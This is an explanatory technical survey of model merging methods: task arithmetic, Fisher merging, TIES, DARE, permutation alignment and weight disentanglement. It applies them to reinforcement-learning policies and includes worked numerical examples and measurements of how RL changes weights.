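# Task arithmetic and model merging for policies trained by reinforcement learning

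## Adding and averaging the weights of trained networks

Model merging builds one neural network out of several by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The simplest merge takes two networks of identical shape and averages each pair of matching weights. The merged network is the same size as either original, takes the same compute to run and needs no further training. Researchers developed the technique on image classifiers and language models trained on labelled examples. More recently, they have asked whether it also works on networks that choose actions, especially those trained by reinforcement learning (RL). In *Merging Decision Transformers*, Lawson and Qureshi (2023) believed they were the first to try merging for decision-making or robot control.

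### Policies and how they learn

A policy is a network that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. A language-model agent observes text, such as a user's request and the output of its last command, and responds by writing more text. A walking robot's policy takes in joint angles and speeds and outputs motor torques. A policy whose outputs are physical actions is called a controller.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a reward function scores the agent's behaviour, and an algorithm changes the policy to raise the score. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the usual loop as alternating between collecting experience in an environment, typically with the latest policy, and using that experience to improve the policy. In on-policy RL, each update uses only experience from the model being trained. *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to accomplish human-level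 performance* (2022) uses "off-policy" for algorithms that also learn from the experience of earlier policies. In offline RL, the algorithm does not interact with the environment and must find a good policy from a fixed set of recorded episodes, which contain states, actions and rewards. Imitation learning is supervised training in which the policy learns to copy recorded actions, and it needs no reward.

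Networks trained by any of these methods are called "policies", which makes the merging literature easy to misread. Successfully merging two robot policies trained by imitation is evidence about supervised training on robot data. The result may carry over to on-policy RL, but this needs testing.

A company that wants one agent to write code and operate phone apps could use joint training, which trains one network on all the tasks at once. In supervised learning, this comes down to pooling the datasets. On-policy RL needs fresh behaviour on the tasks for each round of training, so every environment and reward function has to keep running together throughout. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, identifies this constraint as what makes joint on-policy training demanding and merging attractive. Merging needs only the finished weights, so it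 remains possible when different groups trained the agents and cannot pool what they trained them on.

### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the vocabulary that most later work uses. Start with a base model, whose weights are θ_base. Fine-tune a copy of it on one task to get a specialist with weights θ_A. The task vector is the difference between them:

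τ_A = θ_A − θ_base

It has one entry per weight, and each entry records how far fine-tuning moved that weight and in which direction. To merge n specialists, add up their task vectors, multiply by a scaling factor λ, and add the result to the base model:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_n)

The specialists need a shared starting point, since otherwise matching positions in two networks may do unrelated jobs.

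Plain averaging is a special case of this formula. Lawson and Qureshi write out the algebra for two specialists with a common base, setting λ = 1/2:

θ_base + ½(τ_A + τ_B) = θ_base + ½(θ_A − θ_base) + ½(θ_B − θ_base) = ½(θ_A + θ_B)

Averaging the weights of n specialists is the same as adding their task vectors to the base model with λ = 1/n, because the base model's weights cancel. Each added specialist therefore shrinks the contribution of the others. This does little harm when the networks all learned the same task. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averaged several such fine-tuned versions of a model and often got a better model than the best single version. The shrinkage is a problem when the specialists learned different tasks. Task arithmetic lets λ be chosen independently of n, usually by trying several values on held-out data and keeping the best.

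The performance of task arithmetic depends heavily on the search for λ. *TIES-MERGING* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) merged eight image classifiers, all supervised fine-tunes of one small vision model (ViT-B/32). Averaging, where λ is 1/8, scored 65.8%. Task arithmetic scored 60.4% at the commonly recommended λ of 0.4, and 70.1% with λ tuned on validation data.

### A merge of four weights

Four weights are enough to show what goes wrong. Take two specialists with these task vectors:

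τ_A = (0.8, −0.2, 0.05, 0)

τ_B = (−0.3, −0.4, 0, 0.6)

Averaging gives (0.25, −0.3, 0.025, 0.3). The second weight comes out reasonably, because training lowered it in both specialists and the average lowers it by an amount in between. The first weight has a sign conflict, which means the two task vectors have opposite signs there. Training on task A raised the weight by 0.8, and training on task B lowered it by 0.3. The average keeps less than a third of A's change and still moves the weight in the wrong direction for B.

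B raised the fourth weight by 0.6 and A left it alone, so their changes don't conflict there, but averaging still halves B's change. Raising λ to 1 fixes this dilution. The merged change is then (0.5, −0.6, 0.05, 0.6), which keeps B's full 0.6. However, it also moves the second weight by −0.6, further than either specialist moved it, so no single λ suits all four weights.

Interference is the performance that a merged network loses on one task because of the weight changes added for other tasks. Sign conflicts and dilution can cause it, but they don't always, because the network's output may hardly depend on the affected weights.

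### Fisher merging

Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, tried to take that dependence into account. They treat each specialist's weights as the centre of a probability distribution over good weights for its task, and look for the merged weights that are jointly most probable under all the distributions. If every distribution is a round Gaussian, equally wide in every direction, the answer is the plain average. In practice some weights tolerate change much better than others. So they narrow the Gaussian for each weight according to its Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the network's outputs react to a small change in that weight. The merged value of weight j is then

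θ_merged,j = Σ_i λ_i F_i,j θ_i,j / Σ_i λ_i F_i,j

where F_i,j is the Fisher value of weight j in specialist i and λ_i is an optional weight for the whole specialist. With equal Fisher values and equal λ_i, this is the plain average again.

To estimate the Fisher values, one runs each specialist on N examples from its training data, computes the gradient of the log-probability of its own outputs for each example, squares each entry of the gradient, and averages the squares over the examples. This takes about as much compute as training on N examples. Lawson and Qureshi, who merged policies trained by offline RL for different robots, found that gradients differed in scale from task to task, so they divided each model's Fisher values by their total before merging.

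In the four-weight example, suppose the first weight matters four times as much to A as to B. Its merged change becomes (4 × 0.8 − 0.3)/5 = 0.58, up from 0.25 with plain averaging. If the fourth weight matters three times as much to B as to A, its merged change rises from 0.3 to 0.45. Both results move towards the specialist for which the weight matters more. If a contested weight matters a lot to both, Fisher merging still gives a value about halfway between their changes, which may work well for neither.

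Matena and Raffel merged five fine-tuned BERT models for each of three supervised language tasks, and their method beat plain averaging on all three. It has done less well at merging models fine-tuned on different tasks. In Yadav and colleagues' comparison, it beat averaging but did worse than tuned task arithmetic on every fully fine-tuned model they tested.

### TIES: trim, elect a sign, average what agrees

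Yadav and colleagues built TIES around the two problems in the example. It has three steps, followed by scaling with λ:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest magnitude and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. At each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total, so that the direction with more total movement wins.
3. Average the agreeing entries. Discard entries with the losing sign, ignore zeros, and take the mean of what remains.

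In the example, keeping the top three entries of each vector trims only zeros. The sums are 0.5, −0.6, 0.05 and 0.6, so the elected signs are plus, minus, plus and plus. B's −0.3 at the first weight has the losing sign, so it is excluded from the mean. The merged vector, before scaling, is (0.8, −0.3, 0.05, 0.6). The fourth weight is no longer diluted, because A's zero no longer counts in the mean, and the second weight does not overshoot.

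The first weight now has A's full change of 0.8. This is good for A but leaves B worse off than averaging did, because B's training lowered this weight and TIES raises it by more than three times as much as the average did. With only two specialists, as McClendon points out, TIES averages the entries where their signs agree and keeps only the larger entry where they conflict. This relies on the assumption that the larger change matters more. A harsher trim can also remove the conflict before the vote. If each vector keeps only its two largest entries by magnitude, B's −0.3 is trimmed and the result is (0.8, −0.3, 0, 0.6).

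Some evidence supports the bet, at least for supervised fine-tuning. Yadav and colleagues trained small sets of added parameters on a 3-billion-parameter model for eleven language tasks. Keeping only the largest 20% of each task vector's entries left performance about the same. Performance fell steadily as they randomly flipped more signs among the largest 20 or 30% of entries, but flipping signs among the remaining entries hardly mattered. They also tried taking the signs from a jointly trained model instead of electing them. The merge then scored 72.0, compared with 66.4 for ordinary TIES and 73.1 for the joint model itself. So on these tasks, most of the gap between TIES and the joint model came from choosing wrong signs. This isn't a practical way to merge models, because anyone who has the joint model doesn't need the merge.

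### DARE: drop at random, then rescale

DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), makes task vectors sparse before another rule combines them. It sets each entry to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1−p). At p = 0.9, about nine in ten entries become zero and the rest are multiplied by ten.

A unit in a linear layer adds up its inputs x_j, each multiplied by a weight, so fine-tuning changes the unit's output by the sum of Δ_j x_j, where Δ_j is the change in weight j. DARE keeps each Δ_j with probability 1−p, divides the ones it keeps by 1−p, and sets the rest to zero. The expected value of each change is then (1−p) × Δ_j/(1−p) = Δ_j, so the unit's expected output stays the same. The output from any particular draw will differ from this expectation, but the errors from individual weights tend to cancel when a unit has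 thousands of inputs and the changes are small.

Dropping entries makes collisions rarer. Two specialists' changes to the same weight both survive with probability (1−p)², which is 1% at p = 0.9. In the four-weight example with p = 0.5, one possible draw turns τ_A into (1.6, 0, 0.1, 0) and τ_B into (0, −0.8, 0, 1.2). Averaging those gives (0.8, −0.4, 0.05, 0.6), where the surviving changes don't conflict and keep their original sizes. Another draw might delete A's 0.8 and keep B's −0.3, so four weights are far too few for DARE to be reliable.

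Yu and colleagues removed 90% of the entries, and in some models 99%, without much effect on performance. Without the rescaling, dropping just 30 or 40% noticeably hurt performance. These models all came from supervised fine-tuning, which mostly changed each weight by no more than 0.002. In models that had gone through further pretraining, the changes reached about 0.03, and DARE stopped working. Whether DARE suits an RL-trained policy therefore depends on how much RL changes the weights.

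### How to score a merge

Merged models are most often compared with the specialist for each task. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the retention ratio as the merged model's score on a task divided by the specialist's score. Ilharco and colleagues scored their merged image classifiers in the same way. Merges of two specialists kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of eight kept 91.2%.

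A retention ratio can flatter a merge. If the base model scores 80 on a task and the specialist 84, a "merge" with λ = 0, which is just the base model, retains 95%. So the base model's own score has to appear next to the ratio. Joint training is the third comparison, and the most demanding one when the aim is to replace it. Yadav and colleagues report both specialists and joint training for two T5 language models (seven tasks) and two ViT vision models (eight tasks). These are average scores in percent, all from supervised fine-tuning, with validation data available to every rule except plain averaging:

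| | T5-base | T5-large | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| Joint training | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| Plain averaging | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Fisher merging | 68.9 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 82.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |

Even the best merging rule scores 7.5 to 15.3 points below joint training. Merging works much better with two tasks, where TIES and task arithmetic lost almost nothing relative to the specialists and plain averaging lost about 10%.

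For policies trained by on-policy RL, hardly anyone reports the joint baseline. McClendon does, for language-model agents that carry out tasks in simulated phone and web apps. One specialist trained on easy tasks and the other on medium ones. On the easy test tasks, the base model completed 15.8%, the easy-task specialist 31.6%, the TIES merge 35.1% and the jointly trained model 36.8%. On the medium test tasks, the base model completed 2.1%, the medium-task specialist 10.4%, the merge 8.3% and the jointly trained model 10.4%. The merge's retention ratios are thus 1.11 and 0.80, but there were only 57 easy test tasks and 48 medium ones, so the merge completed just two more easy tasks and one fewer medium task than the specialists. Agent benchmarks are often this small, so retention ratios mean little without the task counts.

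### How the rules rank now

TIES is the best of these rules in the table above, but task arithmetic did best in a larger and more recent test. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) took four language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and twelve public fine-tunes of each, then merged subsets of two to twelve of each model's fine-tunes. With all twelve merged, task arithmetic beat the base model by an average of 1.02 points over sixteen benchmarks, and TIES beat it by 0.13. Two newer methods that rework the main directions of the weight changes, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, scored below the base model.

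Yadav and colleagues measured how much of each specialist's skill survives on its own task, while Hitit and colleagues measured whether merging a mix of fine-tunes, some with overlapping or conflicting aims, improves the base model in general. The choice of λ also matters. Hitit and colleagues ran TIES with λ = 0.1, a value they chose after trying others, which keeps the merged model close to the base model because it adds only a tenth of the combined vector. With two fine-tunes the order was different: TIES beat the base model in 78% of merges and task arithmetic in 49%, though neither moved the average by much more than a tenth of a point.

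They did not test Fisher merging or DARE. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) cautions that results always depend on the model and the configuration, and that linear averaging sometimes beats DARE combined with TIES. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged language-model agents trained by RL. DARE was the strongest of the older rules, with an average score of 63.33, compared with 64.82 for RAM, a rule they designed for such agents.

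## When two networks can be averaged without losing their function

Two networks can compute the same function with completely different weights, and averaging those weights can destroy the function. Task arithmetic avoids this by training every specialist from the same base model. Small controllers often have no base model, so we need to know what the shared starting point provides and whether anything else can replace it.

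### Two neurons in a different order

The function relu(z) returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. With it, one can build a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output that simply copies its input:

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

Network A has two ReLU neurons. The first has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, and the second has −1 for both, so A computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. For x = 3 this gives 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 − 3 = −3. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so its first neuron has −1 for both weights and its second has 1 for both. B also outputs x, because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter.

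Averaging A and B position by position sets all four weights to 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. Stopping short of the midpoint doesn't help much. At a fraction λ of the way from A to B, every weight is 1 − 2λ times its value in A. The signal passes through two layers of weights, so the output is (1 − 2λ)²x, which is only x/4 a quarter of the way from A to B.

A permutation symmetry is a reordering of a network's hidden neurons that leaves its function unchanged. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 of them for a network with three layers of 512 neurons. Training favours no particular ordering, so networks from different random starts will almost certainly end up with different ones. Averaging their weights then mixes neurons with unrelated roles.

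### Measuring the damage

The loss barrier is the rise in loss on the straight line between two networks. For weights θ_A and θ_B with similar loss L,

barrier = max over λ in [0, 1] of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

The barrier is estimated by measuring the network's loss at several points along the line, then subtracting the average loss of the two ends from the highest loss found. In the two-neuron case, with squared error as the loss and inputs whose squares average 1, A and B both have loss 0 and the midpoint has loss 1. The barrier is therefore 1, the same as the loss of a network that always outputs 0.

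Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is about zero (a "mode" is a well-trained set of weights). *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) measured the barrier in classification error instead of loss and treated anything below 2 percentage points as zero.

In most such experiments both networks learned the same task, so a low barrier shows only that averaging preserves that one skill. Two different skills may still interfere when their networks are averaged.

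### How much training two networks must share

Frankle and colleagues used supervised learning to train two copies of each of several image classifiers. Both copies started from the same random weights, but they trained them on the images in different random orders and with different random alterations. Only the copies of the smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, were linearly connected. For the larger networks, the error rose to the level of random guessing between the two copies' weights. Identical starting weights therefore do not guarantee that two networks can be averaged, even though their neurons begin in the same order.

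Frankle and colleagues then trained one network for a while before copying it. Copies of ResNet-20 (a small image classifier) were connected if they had shared the first 3% of training. ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, needed 20%. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, so they repeated the test on two of the networks with every copy training for the full length. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, which showed that the shared early training mattered rather than the shorter time apart.

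Specialists fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share much more of their training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned ImageNet models on other kinds of images, such as sketches and chest X-rays. They generally found no barrier between two fine-tuning runs on the same data, and some points on the line between the two networks' weights did slightly better than either network. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, even when both networks started from the same random weights.

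The fine-tuned networks also stayed closer together. On the sketches, the distance between two of them was 219, compared with 777 for two networks trained from random weights. But distance can't fully explain the result, because on the X-rays the corresponding distances were 200 and 255, and only the networks trained from random weights had a barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues also cite work by Juneja and colleagues (2022) in which fine-tuned models were not always linearly connected.

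Small networks sometimes stay connected without any shared training. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues trained pairs of networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, again starting both networks in a pair from the same random weights. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the barrier was 0.05 percentage points. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, it was 2.86 points at a high learning rate, but a lower rate or a gradual warm-up brought it below 0.25 points. More layers, convolutions and harder datasets raised the barrier.

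Many small controllers are shallow and fully connected, which should make them easier to average, but practitioners often train them with Adam, which may not help. These results also all come from supervised learning, where two copies of a network can see the same images in a different order. Two copies of a policy in on-policy RL differ more in their training data, because they collect different experience as soon as they act differently.

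### Git Re-Basin: reordering neurons before averaging

If the problem is that two networks have their neurons in different orders, one can try to reorder one of them. To do so without changing the function, Git Re-Basin permutes the rows of a layer's weight matrix, which hold the neurons' input weights, and applies the same permutation to the columns of the next layer's matrix, which hold their output weights:

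W_ℓ → P W_ℓ and W_(ℓ+1) → W_(ℓ+1) Pᵀ

The matching step searches for the permutations P that bring network B's weights as close as possible to A's. This is the same as maximising the sum of the products of corresponding weights. In the two-neuron case, every weight in A is the negative of the weight at the same position in B, so the four products add up to −4. Swapping B's neurons raises the sum to 4, so the method swaps them, and the average of the two networks is then A.

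In a deeper network, the best order for one layer's neurons depends on the order in the neighbouring layers, and finding the best combination for all layers together is NP-hard. But if the other layers are held fixed, ordering one layer is a standard assignment problem, like pairing workers with jobs for the highest total score, and fast exact algorithms exist. Git Re-Basin goes through the layers in random order, solves each one in turn and repeats until nothing changes. This takes seconds to a few minutes and needs no data. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried pairing neurons that respond alike to the same inputs, which gave similar results, and learning the permutation by training, which gave the lowest barriers but took much more computation.

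Alignment removed the barrier between independently trained classifiers of handwritten digits. On ImageNet it reduced the barrier by 67%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, pairs of ResNet-20 or VGG-16 networks of standard width still had barriers after alignment. Widening the layers by adding neurons or channels lowered the barriers, and for wide enough ResNets they disappeared.

*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) puts the widening needed for the original result at 16 to 32 times the standard width. In its ResNet-20 experiments, the barriers were still large after alignment at standard and double width. Nobody has fully explained why, but one plausible reason is that a wide layer has many neurons with similar functions, so most neurons in A have a close counterpart in B, while a narrow layer may divide functions among its neurons in a way that has no one-to-one match. The need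 for width is discouraging for small controllers with narrow layers, including the recurrent robot policies that some researchers have tried to align.

Reordering neurons also can't undo other symmetries, such as rescaling. Suppose network C multiplies A's input weights by 4 and divides its output weights by 4. C still outputs x, and its neurons are in the same order as A's. But averaging A and C gives input weights of size 2.5 and output weights of size 0.625, so the merged network outputs about 1.56x. Ainsworth and colleagues note that their method leaves out this kind of rescaling. They also built an artificial pair of solutions that no reordering connects, so connectivity depends on which solutions training reaches as well as on the architecture.

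Their closest test to merging specialists used CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes. One network was trained on 20% of the images from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the second network was trained on the reverse split. The aligned merge had a lower test loss than either network but not a higher accuracy. It did worse than both a network trained on all the data and an ensemble, which keeps both networks and averages their outputs.

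### What newer work has changed

Researchers have known since 2018 that curved paths of low loss connect many pairs of independently trained classifiers. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found such paths for an image generator and for a small model that matches images with captions. These paths don't make averaging two networks any safer, because the average lies on the straight line between them, and the paper's method has to retrain the network repeatedly to stay on the curve.

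Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, asked why training doesn't move networks along these curves, given that the loss stays low throughout. They found that the curvature of the loss rises towards the middle of a path even where the loss stays flat. Noise in training pushes the network back towards the flatter ends. When they started networks partway along a path and restricted updates to that path, the networks moved back to an end, and did so faster with smaller batches or higher learning rates.

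They also studied networks that had shared the first few epochs of training. The rise in curvature between these networks persisted after the loss barrier had disappeared. A merged network may therefore perform well but be at a less stable point than the networks it came from. This could matter for further training, though they didn't test it on merged specialists.

Alignment methods are also improving. According to Kiss and colleagues, Theus and colleagues (2025) were the first to demonstrate linear mode connectivity for independently trained transformers, by allowing a broader class of symmetries than permutations. Kiss and colleagues found that a small step from one aligned network towards the other slightly improves accuracy. For ResNet-20 at 16 times the standard width, a 10% step raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while the same step without alignment lowered it by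 0.07. The gain disappears further along the line, so it is of little use for merging two specialists in equal shares.

### Weight disentanglement

To merge specialists, each task vector has to leave the other tasks alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, turned this into a definition. Let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t, and assume that no input belongs to two tasks. A network f is weight disentangled if

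f(x; θ_base + Σ_t α_t τ_t) = Σ_t g_t(x; α_t τ_t) + g_0(x)

where α_t is the scaling factor for task t, g_t is zero for every input outside D_t, and g_0 is zero for every input that belongs to a task. On an input from task A, the merged network then gives exactly the output that it would give with A's task vector alone. On an input from none of the tasks, it behaves like the base model.

Real networks satisfy this only approximately. To measure how closely, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take inputs from each of two tasks and count how often adding the other task's vector changes the predicted class. The sum of the two rates is the disentanglement error. In CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, the error was small near the base weights and grew when both scaling factors went above 1.

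Merging must rely partly on nonlinear changes in a network's outputs as its weights move. An older explanation was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the outputs change linearly with them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP with its linear approximation around the base weights. With eight task vectors added, the approximation averaged 57.1% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the real network. Fine-tuning the linear approximation from the start did reduce interference, and the merged model kept 85.4% of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 76.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

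The definition describes a successful merge but explains little about what causes one. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) raises this objection, proves a sufficient condition for disentanglement, and shows that the same condition makes weight vectors orthogonal. A training penalty that encourages orthogonality improved several task-arithmetic methods.

### Does disentanglement come from pretraining?

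Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that disentanglement between meaningful tasks is absent in randomly initialised networks, and conclude that it emerges during pretraining. If this held for every network, most small controllers would lack disentanglement, because they have no pretraining.

Two tasks can be perfectly disentangled without pretraining. For example, network A from the beginning, which outputs x, can be trained on two tasks by changing only its output weights. One task has only positive inputs and a target of 3x, and the other has only negative inputs and a target of 2x. The first neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and the second outputs zero for positive ones, so each task changes the output weight of a different neuron. Adding both task vectors to network A therefore gives 3x for positive inputs and 2x for negative ones.

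Comparisons of pretrained and random starts also don't separate two effects of pretraining. Pretraining gives the network useful features, and it shortens the distance the weights move during fine-tuning, as Neyshabur and colleagues measured. CLIP's disentanglement error grew with distance from the base, so some of pretraining's benefit may come just from keeping the task vectors short.

*Model Merging* (2026) shows that adding task vectors after one epoch of full-batch gradient descent is equivalent to one step of joint training. One epoch is a single update, so each task vector is −η∇L_t(θ_base), where η is the learning rate and L_t is the loss on task t. Their sum is −η∇(L_1 + … + L_n)(θ_base), which is the joint training update. This holds for both pretrained and random networks, but a pretrained network may learn a task in a short run, while a random one learns almost nothing in one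 step. In the paper's experiments, merges of models fine-tuned for one epoch matched or beat merges of fully trained ones.

A more basic problem for controllers can be that their tasks often share inputs. A robot can be in the same posture whether it is supposed to walk forwards or backwards. If the observation doesn't include the command, the two tasks require different actions for the same input, and no merging rule can satisfy both. Language-model agents usually avoid this because the prompt contains the task. For a small controller, adding the command to the observation and sharing some early training could each plausibly replace part of what pretraining provides, but neither guarantees disentanglement.

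### Adding weights and adding log-probabilities

Language models output a probability for each possible next token, so one can also combine specialists by combining their outputs. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, start from the base model's log-probabilities and add each specialist's change:

log p_combined = log p_base + Σ_i (log p_i − log p_base) − log Z

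where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the same form as task arithmetic with λ = 1, with log-probabilities in place of weights. They argue that the resemblance helps explain why merging works.

For a linear map, adding the specialists' weight changes to the base weights gives the same output as adding their output changes to the base output. If W_base is the base model's weight matrix and W_i is specialist i's, both sums equal (W_base + Σ(W_i − W_base))x for an input x. If each specialist also changes a separate part of the output, the merged model matches each specialist on its own part. For real networks, Kumar and colleagues rely on the disentanglement condition. If only one task vector changes the output for a given input, the other terms in both sums are zero, and both sums give that specialist's output.

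Outside these two cases, the sums can differ. Suppose a neuron multiplies a positive input x by an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1. One specialist raises the input weight to 1.5 and another raises the output weight to 1.5, so each outputs 1.5x. Adding their output changes to the base gives 2x, but adding their weight changes gives 1.5 × 1.5 × x = 2.25x, because the two changes multiply. With changes of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the results are 1.02x and 1.0201x. The approximation is good for short task vectors but gets worse quickly as they grow. A network with many layers has many such products. The error can be severe when networks don't share a starting point. For networks A and B, averaging the outputs gives x, but averaging the weights gives 0.

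Kumar and colleagues also assume that each specialist behaves exactly like the base model wherever its own skill isn't needed. Their scores cast doubt on this. They used a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both built on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. On the coding test HumanEval+, the base model scored 3.7 and the mathematics specialist scored 13.4, so training on mathematics changed how the model writes code.

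Composing the outputs worked fairly well anyway. On HumanEval+ the combination scored 30.5, ahead of the coding specialist's 24.4. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored 41.2, compared with 50.2 for the mathematics specialist. With more than two specialists, the quality of the text fell sharply. Combining outputs requires running all three models for every token, and the experiments did not merge the same models' weights. They support adding log-probabilities as a method, but they don't test whether adding weights approximates it. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) comes closer to testing this by measuring, for each input, how far the effects of task vectors on the output distribution are from additive.

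Even where the approximation holds, adding log-probabilities may produce a poor controller. Many controllers output a Gaussian distribution over actions. If the base model and the specialists all have the same variance, the formula gives a Gaussian whose mean is the base model's mean action plus each specialist's change to it. Suppose that in some posture the base model applies no torque, one specialist applies +1 to walk forwards and another applies −1 to walk backwards. The combined policy applies 0, so the robot walks in neither direction.

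## How reinforcement learning changes weights compared with supervised training

Task arithmetic and DARE work best when training has changed the weights only a little. How well RL-trained specialists merge therefore depends partly on how much RL changes the weights, how many it changes, and how often two specialists change the same ones. Most measurements of these changes come from language models, often from checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that other groups had published.

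### How many weights RL changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of ten language models from before and after RL. It counted a weight as unchanged if its value differed by no more than 0.00001. By this count, RL left 68.5 to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left 6 to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL applied directly to the pretrained model.

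The paper's seven "RL" algorithms include both on-policy and offline methods. PPO, GRPO and PRIME are on-policy, while DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO learn from a fixed collection of better and worse answers. The three sparsest weight updates, with sparsity from 86.5 to 96.0%, came from the offline methods. The on-policy models ranged from 68.5 to 86.0%.

A similar share of weights changed in nearly every weight matrix, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two runs, one with DPO and one with PRIME, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted runs did at least as well as the originals. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2 on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8 for the full run.

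The support of a task vector is the set of weights that it changes by more than the threshold. The supports of specialists overlap more than their sparsity suggests. Two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. If those weights were chosen at random, 36.7% of one run's support would also be in the other's, but 60.5% was. The two supports therefore shared about 22% of all weights, compared with about 13% expected by chance. In a harder test with different seeds, data and algorithms, PRIME changed 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

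### What 16-bit storage hides

These checkpoints store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Between 1/64 and 1/32, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before its saved value changes. A common learning rate for RL on language models is 0.000001, at which the Adam optimiser moves a weight by roughly 0.000001 per step. The saved value would change only after about 60 steps in the same direction. At a learning rate five times higher, it would change after about 12.

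Training software often keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small steps add up even though they don't show in the checkpoint. If it keeps only the 16-bit weights, each step rounds to zero.

The bfloat16 format matters more than the threshold of 0.00001. For weights larger than about 0.002 in magnitude, neighbouring bfloat16 values are more than 0.00001 apart, so any change in the saved value exceeds the threshold. If a model's weights follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02, only about 8% of them are smaller than that. *No Task Vector Is an Island* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) used no threshold and counted every weight whose saved value differed. In its RL specialists for mathematics and code, 21.0% and 28.0% of the weights had changed, which is within Mukherjee and colleagues' range.

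Raising the threshold can greatly increase the measured match, though. At a threshold of 0.00001, Mukherjee and colleagues' restricted runs matched the full runs on 94.0% of weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. At 0.0001, they matched on all weights. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as evidence that both kinds of run produce nearly the same model. But if RL moves most weights by less than 0.0001, the base model would also match the trained one almost perfectly at that threshold.

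Rounding alone can't explain the gap between RL and SFT, because both kinds of checkpoint use the same format. But rounding hides small changes, so the measured sparsity depends partly on the size of the updates. If SFT moved every weight by 0.0003 and RL moved every weight by 0.00003, weights around 0.02 would all look changed in the SFT checkpoint and unchanged in the RL checkpoint. *Why RL Updates Look Sparse* therefore describes the sparsity as apparent.

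Some of the overlap between supports may also come from rounding. Bfloat16 values are closer together near zero, so an update that is rounded away in a large weight can still change a small one. Two runs from the same base model start with the same small weights, so their supports would overlap more than expected by chance even if training moved all weights by similar amounts.

Rounding can also damage a merge. If specialist A's saved weight is one bfloat16 step above the base model's and specialist B's is unchanged, their average lies halfway between two storable values. Saving the merge in bfloat16 then either restores A's full change or deletes it. Task arithmetic with λ below 0.5 would delete every one-step change that only one specialist made. Rounding removes a smaller share of changes that span many steps, so it should hurt RL specialists more than SFT ones. Repeating a merge in 32-bit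 precision would show how much rounding matters.

### Why the changes are small

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the training data matters more than the use of RL. SFT on the model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. DPO left 81.4% unchanged in a model that had already been through SFT on similar data, but only about 7% in models that had not. A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from its starting point, made hardly any difference. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

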